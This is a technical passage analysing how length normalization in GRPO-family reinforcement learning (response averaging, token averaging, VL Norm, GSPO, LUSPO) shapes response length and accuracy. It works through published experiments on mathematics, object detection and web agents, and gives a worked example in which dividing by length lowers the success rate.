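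To see what an unbiased estimate needs, take a question with at least one right answer and two wrong answers, of lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$. Imagine a change to the policy that moves probability from the first wrong answer to the second and affects nothing else. The expected reward stays the same, so the true gradient in this direction is zero. The effective scores of the two wrong answers are $-b\,w(L_1)$ and $-b\,w(L_2)$, where $b$ is the baseline. The expected update in this direction is therefore proportional to

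$$b\,\big(w(L_1)-w(L_2)\big)$$

If $b$ is positive, this is zero only when $w(L_1)=w(L_2)$. The same must hold for every pair of lengths, so $w$ has to be constant. A function can't be both constant and proportional to $1/L$ unless all responses have the same length.

Schwab cites a July 2026 preprint by Ding and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*, whose title states this conflict. Outcome rewards are scores for the finished response, as in all the examples here.

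Learning the weights during training, as λ-GRPO does, may produce a useful compromise for a particular model. But if the learned weights vary with length, the example with two wrong answers also applies to them.

#### Balancing right and wrong answers through the baseline

Right and wrong answers can balance without every response having equal influence, so balancing them doesn't require dividing by response length. A program could keep a constant divisor and change the baseline to the fraction of the group's tokens that are in right answers. In the original four-response group, this is 600/1,600, or 0.375. Right answers then get an advantage of 0.625 and wrong ones −0.375. Multiplying these by the 600 right and 1,000 wrong tokens gives totals of 375 and −375. After the failure grows, the baseline is 0.15 and the totals are 510 and −510.

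This baseline depends on each response's own reward and length, so it isn't exactly unbiased. Leaving each response out of its own baseline fixes that but makes the balance only approximate. The long failure would still have far more influence than the short one.

#### A loss with a fixed target

The conflict also depends on the kind of loss. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) studies a loss that measures each response's squared distance from a target. Under the paper's assumptions, only one policy makes all these distances zero, and multiplying each response's term by any fixed positive weight doesn't change that policy. Weighting by $1/L$ then matters only if the model can't make every distance zero, in which case it affects how the remaining error is spread across responses. At equal distance from the target, a 100-token response counts ten times as much as a 1,000-token one.

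GRPO has no fixed target of this kind. Its weights multiply the scores, so they change which responses the update favors, even for a model with unlimited flexibility.

### Is VL Norm unbiased?

He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, claim to have an averaging rule that is unbiased and also has the least possible noise. The rule also goes by the name Delta L Normalization. Its weight for a response of length $L_i$ is

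$$x_i=\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{L_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j L_j^{-\alpha}}$$

where $M$ is a constant and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ all responses get the same weight, which is the constant divisor of Dr. GRPO. He and colleagues mostly recommend $\alpha=1$.

The motive for this weighting is that long responses give noisier gradients. He and colleagues sampled 128 responses to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B and measured how far each response's gradient in part of the last layer was from the average. The squared distance grew in proportion to length. If the responses are independent measurements of the same quantity and the long ones are less accurate, the standard statistical approach is to give the long ones less weight. Because the weights always add up to $1/M$, the weighted sum should still be right on average.

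The argument fails because responses of different lengths don't measure the same quantity. The average weighted gradient equals the average weight times the average gradient only if the weight is the same for every response or length and gradient are uncorrelated.

They are correlated whenever training can change how long responses are. Take all responses of a given length $\ell$ and average the gradient of their log-probability. The result is exactly

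$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,\big|\,L=\ell\big]=\nabla_\theta\log P(L=\ell)$$

This is the direction that makes length $\ell$ more likely, so it generally differs between lengths. Giving more weight to short responses changes the balance between these directions.

In the four-response group, VL Norm at $\alpha=1$ gives a token in the 200-token failure four times the penalty of a token in the 800-token failure, as GRPO does. At this setting, VL Norm multiplies GRPO's update for a group by a common factor, so the direction for that group is the same. At $\alpha=0.75$, the penalty ratio is about 2.8.

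The rule does correct the size of the update. GRPO's updates shrink as responses get longer during training, as He and colleagues point out, and VL Norm compensates for this. The benefit may be limited in practice. Yu and colleagues, for example, used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so a slow, uniform shrinkage mostly cancels out.

If the assumption behind VL Norm were true, GRPO would create no incentive for long wrong answers, contrary to the original criticism. Under that assumption, the analysis by He and colleagues shows that GRPO's expected update is the true gradient multiplied by the average of $1/L$, so the update would have the right direction but the wrong step size.

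Their analysis of noise is more useful. Under the same assumptions, they show that response averaging has the least noise relative to the size of the update, and that token averaging and a constant divisor both have the same higher level. In the four-response group, their formulas give those two rules 17% more relative noise than response averaging, and 79% more after the failure grows to 3,200 tokens. Dividing each response's loss by its length therefore reduces relative noise, although it makes the update's direction somewhat wrong.

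### Comparisons of accuracy and stability

He and colleagues compared the averaging rules on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown and on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a limit of 3,072 tokens. The first three rows and the last one all divide advantages by the standard deviation and differ only in the averaging rule. Each figure is the percentage accuracy of the best checkpoint.

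| Rule | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B | Math, 3B | Math, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response averaging | 81.1 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 |
| Token averaging | 80.0 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| Constant divisor | 78.1 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| Dr. GRPO (constant divisor, no standard deviation) | 75.5 | 80.9 | 50.6 | 57.9 |
| VL Norm, α = 1 | 84.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 59.0 |

On Countdown, response averaging beat token averaging and the constant divisor, and it had the highest score of all on the 7B model. With the limit raised to 8,192 tokens, the 3B model reached 87.4% with response averaging, 84.1% with token averaging and 81.9% with the constant divisor. On mathematics, these three rules scored within a point of each other.

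The rule with the correct average gradient did worst of the three on Countdown. He and colleagues attribute this to noise. Responses on Countdown often ran past the token limit, and these dominated the gradient under the rules that give long responses more total weight. Entropy also spiked under those rules, often together with sudden drops in accuracy. Because a training run has a limited number of steps and responses per step, a slightly biased gradient can work better than an unbiased one if it is less noisy.

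The table also shows how each of Dr. GRPO's two changes affected accuracy. Replacing response averaging with a constant divisor lowered the two Countdown scores by 3.0 and 3.7 points and made little difference on mathematics. Removing the standard deviation as well lowered one Countdown score by 2.6 points and raised the other by 1.9. He and colleagues don't report response lengths separately for right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from these runs whether the constant divisor shortened wrong answers.

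VL Norm did better than response averaging in two of the four settings, and nearly as well in the other two. At $\alpha=0.75$, it had the best mathematics scores, 51.7% and 59.2%. At $\alpha=1$, its update direction within a group matches GRPO's, so the gains at that value must come from how it weights groups against each other and over time. When VL Norm replaced token averaging in DAPO's full recipe on Countdown, the 3B model reached 86.6% after 375 steps instead of 1,000.

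He et al. also tried DAPO's two measures against overlong responses in this setting, and neither helped. Leaving truncated responses out of the loss produced the longest responses, probably because running past the limit no longer carried a penalty. The reward penalty for long responses produced the shortest ones and limited performance. Both measures had raised accuracy in the original DAPO experiments, which used a much larger model and a limit of 20,480 tokens.

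Another comparison slightly favors response averaging. *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with several baseline methods, including GRPO and DAPO. GRPO scored higher than DAPO on four of six benchmarks, with the largest gap on AMC 2023 (37.8% against 34.7%). DAPO led by less than half a point on the other two. The paper's formulas for the two methods have different clipping limits, so the averaging rule may not explain the difference. AIME 2024 is also a small test, and GRPO's 2.9-point lead there amounts to seven correct answers out of 240.

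These results don't support a general ranking of the normalization rules, and the studies disagree even about stability. Nohara and colleagues found that response averaging was the unstable rule, whereas He and colleagues saw more instability with token averaging and a constant divisor. The variation in response lengths, the gap between right and wrong lengths, and the number of truncated responses could all contribute to these differences, but none of these studies varied them independently.

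#### Longer responses under token averaging

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown and found that DAPO consistently gave longer responses than GRPO. This is the opposite of what one might expect if response averaging lengthens wrong answers. With a weak penalty for drifting from the reference model, GRPO's responses became especially short, and some gave an answer with no reasoning.

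Both methods give a single reward to the finished response, so Lian's account of DAPO can't be right as stated. Lian suggests that DAPO's loss gives the model feedback at every step, and that the model therefore extends its output to collect more reward.

A better explanation is that response averaging favors short correct answers. On Countdown, a model can sometimes find the solution without writing out its attempts. Once short correct answers are common enough for training to reinforce them, GRPO could make responses shorter overall. Token averaging removes most of this advantage, so the model keeps producing longer correct answers. Learning from long correct solutions is the first of DAPO's two reasons for switching to token averaging.

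In the Countdown run by Samineni and colleagues, wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO. This is compatible with Lian's result, because Lian reports the length of all responses together, and the same model can produce short right answers and long wrong ones.

The extra length did not reliably improve accuracy. Lian's best version of DAPO, which left out dynamic sampling, beat GRPO by 53.3% to 50.8% on GSM8K and by 30.0% to 28.2% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. It led by only 0.7 points on MATH and tied on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. DAPO as Lian describes it also has a higher upper clipping limit than GRPO and no penalty for drift, and either could affect length. The comparison therefore shows that switching from GRPO to DAPO can lengthen responses, but not how much of the difference comes from the averaging rule.

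## GSPO and object detection, where the division shortens outputs

On Countdown, GRPO may have shortened responses because short right answers were common. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, a February 2026 paper from the Chinese company Meituan, compares GRPO with GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) by training the same model on the same data with each method. Responses grew longer under GRPO and kept shrinking under GSPO. Both methods divide each response's update by its length, so the division alone can't explain the difference.

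### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced GSPO to stabilize training when a program makes several updates on the same batch of responses. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that generated the responses. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's gradient by that token's probability ratio. Zheng and colleagues argue that a ratio based on one sampled token mostly adds noise, which builds up over long responses. Since the reward scores the whole response, they use one ratio for the whole response:

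$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/L_i}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without the exponent, a few tokens could change the ratio drastically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping limits.

GSPO's objective averages $\min(s_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i)A_i)$ over the group. Anyone who checks this formula for a length divisor won't find one, because the division is hidden in the exponent. It appears in the gradient of an unclipped response:

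$$\nabla_\theta\,(s_iA_i)=s_iA_i\,\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

When $s_i$ is close to 1, each token has the same weight as under response averaging.

### How clipping could favor right answers

GSPO's clipping removes a response's entire update if the ratio has moved too far in the favored direction. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) works out the cases:

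| Response | Ratio below the lower limit | Ratio between the limits | Ratio above the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (positive advantage) | update kept | update kept | no update |
| Wrong (negative advantage) | no update | update kept | update kept |

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* bases its explanation on this asymmetry. In GRPO, the push toward short right answers and the push toward long wrong ones roughly cancel, because both sides have equal total weight. Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped, and so discarded, about a hundred times as large a fraction of tokens as GRPO did. Developers usually set the upper clipping limit farther from 1 than the lower one, so clipping should remove more wrong answers than right ones. The remaining updates then come mostly from right answers, for which the division favors shorter outputs.

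The Meituan experiments used limits of 0.998 and 1.0025. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore drops out of training once its probability has fallen to about 14% of its original value, while a right answer of the same length drops out only when it has become 12 times as likely. On a logarithmic scale, the right answer can move 25% farther than the wrong one.

The effective score from the earlier analysis, a response's advantage divided by its length, shows why this matters. Suppose there are eight responses of 1,000 tokens, four right with an advantage of 0.5 and four wrong with an advantage of −0.5. If all eight became 10% longer, the effective scores of the right answers would fall by 0.00018 in total and those of the wrong answers would rise by the same amount, so the update creates no net incentive to change length. If clipping removes two of the wrong answers, the scores of the remaining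 two would rise by only 0.00009 in total, which leaves a net incentive for shorter responses.

The weakest part of the Meituan paper's explanation is the claim that clipping removes more wrong answers than right ones, because the paper gives no count of either. *ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) raises the opposite concern, that a few wrong answers could dominate the update. Clipping never removes a wrong answer that has become more likely, and the answer's weight grows with its ratio. This is a real danger for GRPO, whose token ratios can move far from 1, but GSPO's ratio stays much closer to 1. A 1,000-token wrong answer that has become 100 times as likely has a GSPO ratio of about 1.005, which adds only 0.5% to its weight. The objection therefore doesn't refute the Meituan explanation, but a count of clipped responses would be a much better defense of it.

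Zheng and colleagues' results fit the explanation less well. Their limits, 0.9997 and 1.0004, were tighter and more lopsided than Meituan's, which should have made the imbalance at least as strong. Yet they report that GSPO outperformed GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model and kept improving as they extended the generation length. They mention no collapse in length, so whatever shortened the responses in the Meituan run, GSPO's loss does not always have that effect.

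### Multiplying the loss by length

The Meituan correction, called LUSPO, multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by the response's length. This cancels the factor $1/L_i$ and leaves

$$s_iA_i\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

Every token in an unclipped response now has a weight that doesn't depend on the response's length, as with a constant divisor. The correction doesn't change which responses the program clips. If the unclipped responses are mostly right answers, those answers still dominate the update, but a short right answer no longer gets a bigger boost per token than a long one.

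The Meituan researchers compared GSPO and LUSPO on three models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They trained the two text models on DAPO-MATH-17k, a set of mathematics problems with integer answers, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. They trained the third model, which also reads images, on ViRL39K, a set of questions about diagrams, charts and science, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The reward was 0 or 1 for correctness, plus 0.5 for following the required format, minus up to 0.3 for responses close to the token limit.

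Response length collapsed only when the image model was trained on ViRL39K with GSPO. With LUSPO, that model's responses stayed long and stable in length. On the two text models, responses grew faster under LUSPO than under GSPO. The table gives average test length in tokens and average accuracy in percent. The paper reports test length only for the text models.

| Model | Length, GSPO | Length, LUSPO | Accuracy, GSPO | Accuracy, LUSPO |
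|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base (text) | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (text) | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (images) | – | – | 43.6 | 45.6 |

The accuracy figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks for the first model, AIME 2024 and 2025 for the second, and six visual reasoning benchmarks for the third. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 30-billion-parameter model scored 59.2% with GSPO and 76.3% with LUSPO, a difference of about five problems out of 30.

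LUSPO's gains over GSPO on the image model were uneven, although the paper describes LUSPO as consistently better. On DynaMath, LUSPO scored 24.6% and GSPO scored 25.9%, which the paper lists as a gain of 0.7 points. Two other benchmarks, WeMath and LogicVista, account for nearly all of the improvement in the average.

### Did shorter responses lower accuracy?

The Meituan paper argues that LUSPO is more accurate because its longer responses give the model more room to explore and solve harder problems. The paper's results on the image model don't support this explanation very well.

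GRPO and GSPO moved that model's response length in opposite directions, but their average accuracies were similar. GRPO reached 44.0% and GSPO reached 43.6%, both well above the model's 39.2% before training. If the collapse in length had done serious harm, the gap between the two methods should have been larger than 0.4 points.

A second experiment stopped the collapse by changing the data. The researchers added the DAPO-MATH-17k problems to ViRL39K, each paired with a blank image. These problems need more reasoning, and adding them made GSPO's responses grow longer. GSPO's average accuracy was still 43.6%, and LUSPO still led with 45.9%. The collapse therefore can't explain the gap, though length may have contributed, since LUSPO's responses were still longer than GSPO's.

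LUSPO also gives long correct answers more total weight, which could improve a model's reasoning even if its responses stayed the same length. Giving these answers more weight was DAPO's first reason for abandoning response averaging. LUSPO makes the gradient thousands of times larger too, but the experiments used AdamW, which cancels most of a uniform increase.

*ReSPO* offers some indirect evidence that its method's higher accuracy doesn't come only from longer responses. The method, also called ReSPO, sums over tokens without dividing by length, like LUSPO, and replaces clipping with a smooth function of the probability ratio. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with ReSPO, GRPO, GSPO and a fourth method, making 8, 16 or 32 updates on each batch of responses. They sorted the test responses from each setting into ten groups by length. ReSPO had the highest accuracy in 24 of the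 30 groups, and accuracy fell toward the longest responses for every method. A length group can contain answers to different questions for different methods, so question difficulty may account for part of these results.

No experiment on the two text models separates the effect of length from the correction's other effects. The 30-billion-parameter model plausibly needed its extra 4,000 tokens on AIME problems, but Nohara and colleagues showed experimentally that responses can also grow past the useful length.

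### A model that lists objects

*Falcon Perception-HD* (August 2026) trains a 0.6-billion-parameter model that takes an image and a phrase and lists every object matching the phrase. For each object, the model gives a center, a bounding box size and a mask that marks the object's pixels. A longer output therefore lists more objects, and some test images contain 500. This means a length incentive affects the content of the answer, whereas in a mathematical solution it might only add or remove wordiness.

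The reward compares the list with reference annotations, which people corrected by hand for the crowded images:

$$R=-(\text{missed objects}+0.3\times\text{spurious objects})$$

A duplicate counts as spurious. If an object has probability $p$ of being real and not yet on the list, adding it changes the expected reward by $p-0.3(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is above 23%. So the reward encourages the model to report objects even when it is rather unsure of them.

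*Falcon Perception-HD* argues that response averaging works against this because it gives tokens in long lists less weight than tokens in short ones. The paper says that lists for crowded images can exceed 30,000 tokens. This appears to conflict with its training settings, which allow at most 1,856 new tokens, but the argument depends only on the ratio of the lengths. The paper also assumes that short lists are more likely to have positive advantages early in training, in which case updates would teach the model to stop early.

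That assumption doesn't fit well with the paper's explanation that reinforcement learning helped because lists that stopped too early got negative advantages. Both could be true at different times. Before this training, about 35% of the model's masks on the main benchmark were duplicates when no separate program filtered them out. Each duplicate lowers the score by 0.3, so a long list with many duplicates could score worse than a short one.

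#### How sure the model has to be

Response averaging can discourage reporting even without that assumption. The paper doesn't calculate this, but it follows from the reward formula and the effective score. Suppose a list contains 400 objects and its reward is 100 above the group's average, an advantage of 0.25 per object. Since each object takes up about the same number of tokens, adding another raises the effective score only if it is expected to add more than 0.25 to the reward. To meet that threshold, the object must have at least a 42% chance of being real. With a constant divisor, the required chance stays at the 23% set by the reward formula.

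In a bad list, the distortion goes the other way. If a list has 200 objects and its reward is 100 below average, its advantage per object is −0.5. Adding an object that is certainly spurious lowers the reward by only 0.3, so it raises the advantage per object. Response averaging therefore makes the model too cautious about adding objects to good lists and too willing to add them to bad ones. Dividing by length shortens good mathematical solutions and lengthens bad ones, and in object detection it changes which objects the model reports.

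#### The comparison of divisors

*Falcon Perception-HD* isolates the effect of the length divisor better than the Dr. GRPO experiment did, because its two runs differ only in that divisor. Both runs divide advantages by the standard deviation and make a single update per batch without clipping probability ratios. The table groups images by the number of objects they contain and shows the $F_1$ for each group. $F_1$ is a score out of 100 that falls when the model misses objects or reports spurious ones.

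| Training | 50–100 objects | 100–200 | 200–300 | Over 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| Response averaging | 80.6 | 81.4 | 78.7 | 61.2 |
| Constant divisor | 80.2 | 80.4 | 74.5 | 69.8 |

On images with more than 300 objects, where the model most needs to produce long lists, the constant divisor scored 8.6 points higher than response averaging. The paper concludes that response averaging gave those lists too little weight. It doesn't report how many objects each version listed, so the lower score isn't direct proof that response averaging produced shorter lists. Missed objects are the more likely cause of the lower score, because the untrained model tended to stop early in crowded scenes.

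The other columns complicate this explanation. Response averaging improved on the original model in every group, so it did not obviously make the model report fewer objects than before. On images with 200 to 300 objects, it beat the constant divisor by 4.2 points, although a general preference for short lists should have lowered its score there too.

The constant divisor also changes how much each image contributes to training. At equal advantage, a list of 400 objects has ten times the total weight of a list of 40, instead of the same weight. The model may have done better on the most crowded images, and worse on the others, simply because the crowded images supplied more of the training signal. This would explain why the constant divisor does better only above around 300 objects.

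The size of the difference is also uncertain, because two models trained with the constant divisor differ by nearly as much as the two divisors do. The paper's final model, which used the constant divisor, scored 79.5 on images with 200 to 300 objects and 77.3 on those with more than 300, which is 5.0 and 7.5 points higher than the constant-divisor run in the table. The paper doesn't explain this gap.

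### Which way the division pushes

A single calculation gives the direction of the length incentive in all these cases. Imagine that an update could make every response 1% longer without changing its reward. Each effective score $A_i/L_i$ would move about 1% closer to zero. This lowers the scores of right answers and raises those of wrong ones, so the total rises exactly when

$$\sum_{i\ \text{not clipped}}\frac{A_i}{L_i}<0$$

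Dividing by length pushes toward longer responses if wrong answers dominate this sum and toward shorter ones if right answers do. With a graded reward like the one for object lists, an answer counts as right if it scores above the group's average and wrong if it scores below.

The dominant side depends on how many responses on each side are left unclipped and how long those responses are. A short response counts for more because its advantage is divided by a smaller number. The table shows both effects for groups of two right and two wrong answers, with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5.

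| Length of right answers | Length of wrong answers | Clipped | Sum | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | none | 0 | none |
| 400 | 400 | one wrong answer | +0.00125 | shorter |
| 200 | 800 | none | +0.00375 | shorter |
| 800 | 200 | none | −0.00375 | longer |
| 800 | 200 | one wrong answer | −0.00125 | longer |

The second row is Meituan's explanation of GSPO. The third and fourth rows describe GRPO without clipping, and they match the condition derived from *Cliff*'s count of ending tokens when the length division is included. In the last row, clipping removes a wrong answer, but training still favors longer outputs because the right answers are so much longer. The same may have happened with GSPO on hard mathematics problems, where long solutions are more often right.

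For object lists, the length incentive could change direction during training. While long lists are full of duplicates and score badly, the situation is similar to the third row, and the division favors short lists. Once complete lists score best, it is similar to the fourth row, and training favors longer lists overall. Even then, the best and longest lists get the smallest boost per token, so the division still makes the model extend its lists too little.

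The calculation leaves out the reward's effect on length, which can be stronger. With the same GSPO loss and image model, responses shrank on ViRL39K and grew when the training data also included harder mathematics problems.

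## Multi-step agents and an update that can lower the success rate

In the experiments so far, the model writes one response and then gets its reward. An agent instead works in steps. It looks at a web page or a program's output, writes a response that ends in an action, sees the result and continues. Researchers call the whole sequence a trajectory, and it usually gets a single reward at the end. Trajectories can differ greatly in length because an agent may finish after one step or continue without finishing until it reaches the step limit.

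### Dividing by steps in a web-browsing agent

In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, to carry out tasks on real websites. At each step the model gets a screenshot and its previous response, and it chooses an action such as clicking or typing. The limit is 10, 20 or 30 steps, depending on the task's difficulty. Another model judges whether the agent succeeded, and the reward is 0 or 1.

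The usual multi-step form of GRPO divides each trajectory's loss by its number of steps. At the start of training in Bai and colleagues' work, failed trajectories averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1. At equal advantage, dividing by the number of steps therefore gives a token in a typical success about 2.4 times the weight of a token in a typical failure. Bai and colleagues argue that this teaches the agent to take too many steps, and they divided by a constant 10 instead, which was the step limit for easy tasks.

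The constant divisor made trajectories shorter, but success on test tasks was nearly the same with both divisors throughout training. When the loss was divided by the number of steps, the agent took more steps, and its response at each step grew by about a third, to around 240 tokens. Both versions divide advantages by the standard deviation, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the Dr. GRPO experiment, but it has only one run per setting.

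Some claims about the constant go further than this comparison supports. Bai and colleagues credit it with large gains on the harder tasks, but those gains come from comparing their whole system, which reached 45.4% on the test tasks, with an earlier one that reached 42.9%. The two systems also differ in how they use failed trajectories and how they handle data from slightly outdated policies. The paper's conclusion mentions a further 1.80-fold speedup per training step, but according to its appendix, the time per step fell by 18–19% over a run with the constant, a speedup of about 1.2-fold, and by 4–5% without it.

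#### Why the agent wrote more at each step

Neither divisor depends on how many tokens the agent writes within a step, so the longer responses need an indirect explanation. Bai and colleagues trace them to the prompt, which tells the agent to keep a running memory and include it in every response. With more steps, the memory gains more entries and the responses get longer. Dividing by steps also made the memory less orderly. In one of the two models, only 7% of trajectories ended with the same set of memory headings they started with, compared with 65% with the constant divisor.

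As a check, Bai and colleagues also trained an agent with RAFT++, which learns only from successful trajectories but still divides by the number of steps. The agent's memory grew too, though less, and they conclude that the divisor is the cause. But with no failures in the update, the effective score of a trajectory with $L$ steps is $1/L$, so the division favors shorter trajectories. The growth under RAFT++ is therefore better evidence for some other cause.

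Bai and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agent to compress its memory. They describe this as a failure, but their counts show that it slowed the memory's growth. With the original prompt and the division by steps, the memory gained a net 0.85 entries per step in successful trajectories. The new prompt cut this to 0.56, about the same as before training. In failed trajectories, it cut the growth from 0.82 to 0.46, which was still more than the 0.20 before training. The constant divisor reduced growth further than the prompt did, to 0.20 in successful trajectories and 0.33 in failed ones.

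#### Long failures don't outweigh short successes

Bai and colleagues say that successes were too rare and too short to offset the long failures. But in GRPO, rare successes get larger advantages, and short ones get more weight per step. Take a group of eight trajectories, with three successes of 5.1 steps each and five failures of 12.5 steps each. The plain advantages are +0.625 for each success and −0.375 for each failure, so they total +1.875 and −1.875. Dividing by length changes these totals to +0.37 and −0.15. Their sum is positive, so by the test in the previous section, the division pushes toward shorter trajectories overall. It still favors longer failures over shorter ones, which could leave the agent taking more steps than it would if the loss were divided by a constant.

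The code also differs from the formula. According to AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design*, the code divides each advantage by 10 and then averages the loss over all response tokens in the batch. The corrected method is therefore token averaging over the whole batch, and the 10 only changes the size of the update. The uncorrected setting uses the same batch average, so the experiment still isolates the effect of dividing by the number of steps.

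### Agent-training methods that keep length in the update

Other developers of agents divide by length on purpose. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an NVIDIA method that samples one trajectory per prompt and uses the batch's average reward as the baseline. This avoids waiting for several attempts at the same task, some of which may take far longer than others. The method averages each trajectory's loss over its tokens, as response averaging does.

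Hu and colleagues tested this choice on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they were training to solve math problems with a Python tool. They took a model after 900 updates and trained it for about 150 more, once with each averaging rule.

| | Mean length (tokens) | Cut off at the limit | Tool calls | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 2,573 | 18.8% | 3.87 | 0.430 |
| Response averaging | 2,518 | 17.2% | 4.01 | 0.477 |
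| Token averaging | 3,947 | 45.3% | 2.18 | 0.403 |

This is the opposite of what happened with the web agent. Trajectories grew by half when the program stopped dividing by length.

Hu and colleagues attribute the growth to an imbalance across the whole batch. If failures are longer than successes, they explain, the negative weights outweigh the positive ones under token averaging. *Balanced Aggregation* measured the same imbalance within a group.

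The imbalance alone doesn't explain why responses got longer. Adding the same amount to every token's weight leaves the expected update unchanged, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does. The count of ending tokens in *Cliff* even suggests that a negative total should shorten responses.

Noise is a more likely cause. With a baseline taken from the whole batch, every attempt at a task the agent never solves has a negative advantage. Without division by length, the updates from these attempts cancel on average, but long trajectories produce large updates, and a batch of 128 trajectories may contain too few such attempts for the updates to cancel. He and colleagues likewise found that long, truncated responses dominated the gradient on Countdown. However, Hu and colleagues made the switch from only one checkpoint, so the result may not hold for other models or stages of training.

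Dividing by length with a batch-wide baseline can favor longer failures on tasks the agent never solves. Still, responses became shorter in the longest FlashREINFORCE run, which trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 6,000 updates and raised its average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 from 21.7% to 33.7%. But Hu and colleagues trained that model only on problems it had initially solved 20–80% of the time, so there were few problems beyond its ability that could have encouraged longer responses.

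Length can also enter through the baseline. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presents a coding agent trained from Kimi K3 by reinforcement learning. According to Schwab, the training subtracts a length-weighted average reward to reduce noise. If the weights are proportional to length and rewards are 0 or 1, this baseline is the fraction of all tokens that belong to successful trajectories. As shown for DAPO, this baseline balances the total weight of right and wrong answers under a constant divisor. It creates no length incentive on average if the loss isn't also divided by length and each trajectory's baseline excludes that trajectory.

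### An example in which failure becomes more likely

A length incentive may waste tokens while the success rate still rises, as happened with the web agent. But dividing by length can also make the expected update lower the success rate. Schwab shows this in the October 2026 preprint that contains the proof about batch baselines, using an example with only three possible outcomes that can be checked by hand.

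A policy handles one request in one of three ways. It fails after 100 steps with probability 0.1, succeeds after 1 step with probability 0.1, or succeeds after 100 steps with probability 0.8. Its average reward is 0.9. The effective score $(R-b)/L$, with this average as the baseline $b$, is therefore

- $(0-0.9)/100=-0.009$ for the failure,
- $(1-0.9)/1=0.1$ for the short success,
- $(1-0.9)/100=0.001$ for the long success.

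The policy stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each outcome. It turns the logits $\theta_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do for tokens:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

For such a policy, the expected update to each logit is the outcome's probability times the difference between its effective score $f_i$ and the average effective score $\bar f$:

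$$\Delta\theta_i=p_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

Here $\bar f=0.1\times(-0.009)+0.1\times0.1+0.8\times0.001=0.0099$. The true gradient has the same form but uses the plain rewards 0, 1 and 1 instead of the effective scores, and 0.9 instead of $\bar f$. The last row of the table shows how the probabilities start to change if the program adds the divided update to the logits.

| | Failure, 100 steps | Success, 1 step | Success, 100 steps |
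|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Effective score | −0.009 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Divided update to the logit | −0.00189 | +0.00901 | −0.00712 |
| True gradient | −0.09 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Change in probability | +0.00031 | +0.00140 | −0.00171 |

To see whether an update helps, multiply it by the true gradient, entry by entry, and add up the products:

$$(-0.00189)(-0.09)+(0.00901)(0.01)+(-0.00712)(0.08)=-0.0003094$$

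The result is how fast the success rate changes as the policy moves in the direction of the update. It is negative, so a small step in that direction lowers the success rate.

The update lowers the failure's logit, but it lowers the long success's logit almost four times as much, and probabilities depend on the differences between logits. The short success has such a high effective score that the long success scores below average. Because the long success is eight times as common as the failure, its logit falls much more under the softmax formula. Most of the probability that the long success loses goes to the short success, and the rest goes to the failure.

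A larger batch doesn't fix this. The expected update has the same direction for any batch of two or more trajectories, because the batch baseline only multiplies it by a constant.

The harm is temporary if training keeps moving probability to the short success. If the probability of failure is still 10%, the update will again raise the success rate once the short success reaches a probability of about 31%.

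### When the direction can reverse

A difference in length between successes and failures isn't enough to reverse the update. Suppose that all successes have length $L_+$ and all failures have length $L_-$. Schwab shows that the divided update is then the true gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{1-p}{L_+}+\frac{p}{L_-}$$

where $p$ is the success rate. Making success more likely and making failure less likely are the same change, so a weaker penalty on failures only makes the step smaller. The direction can change only if lengths vary among the successes or among the failures, as they do among the successes in the example.

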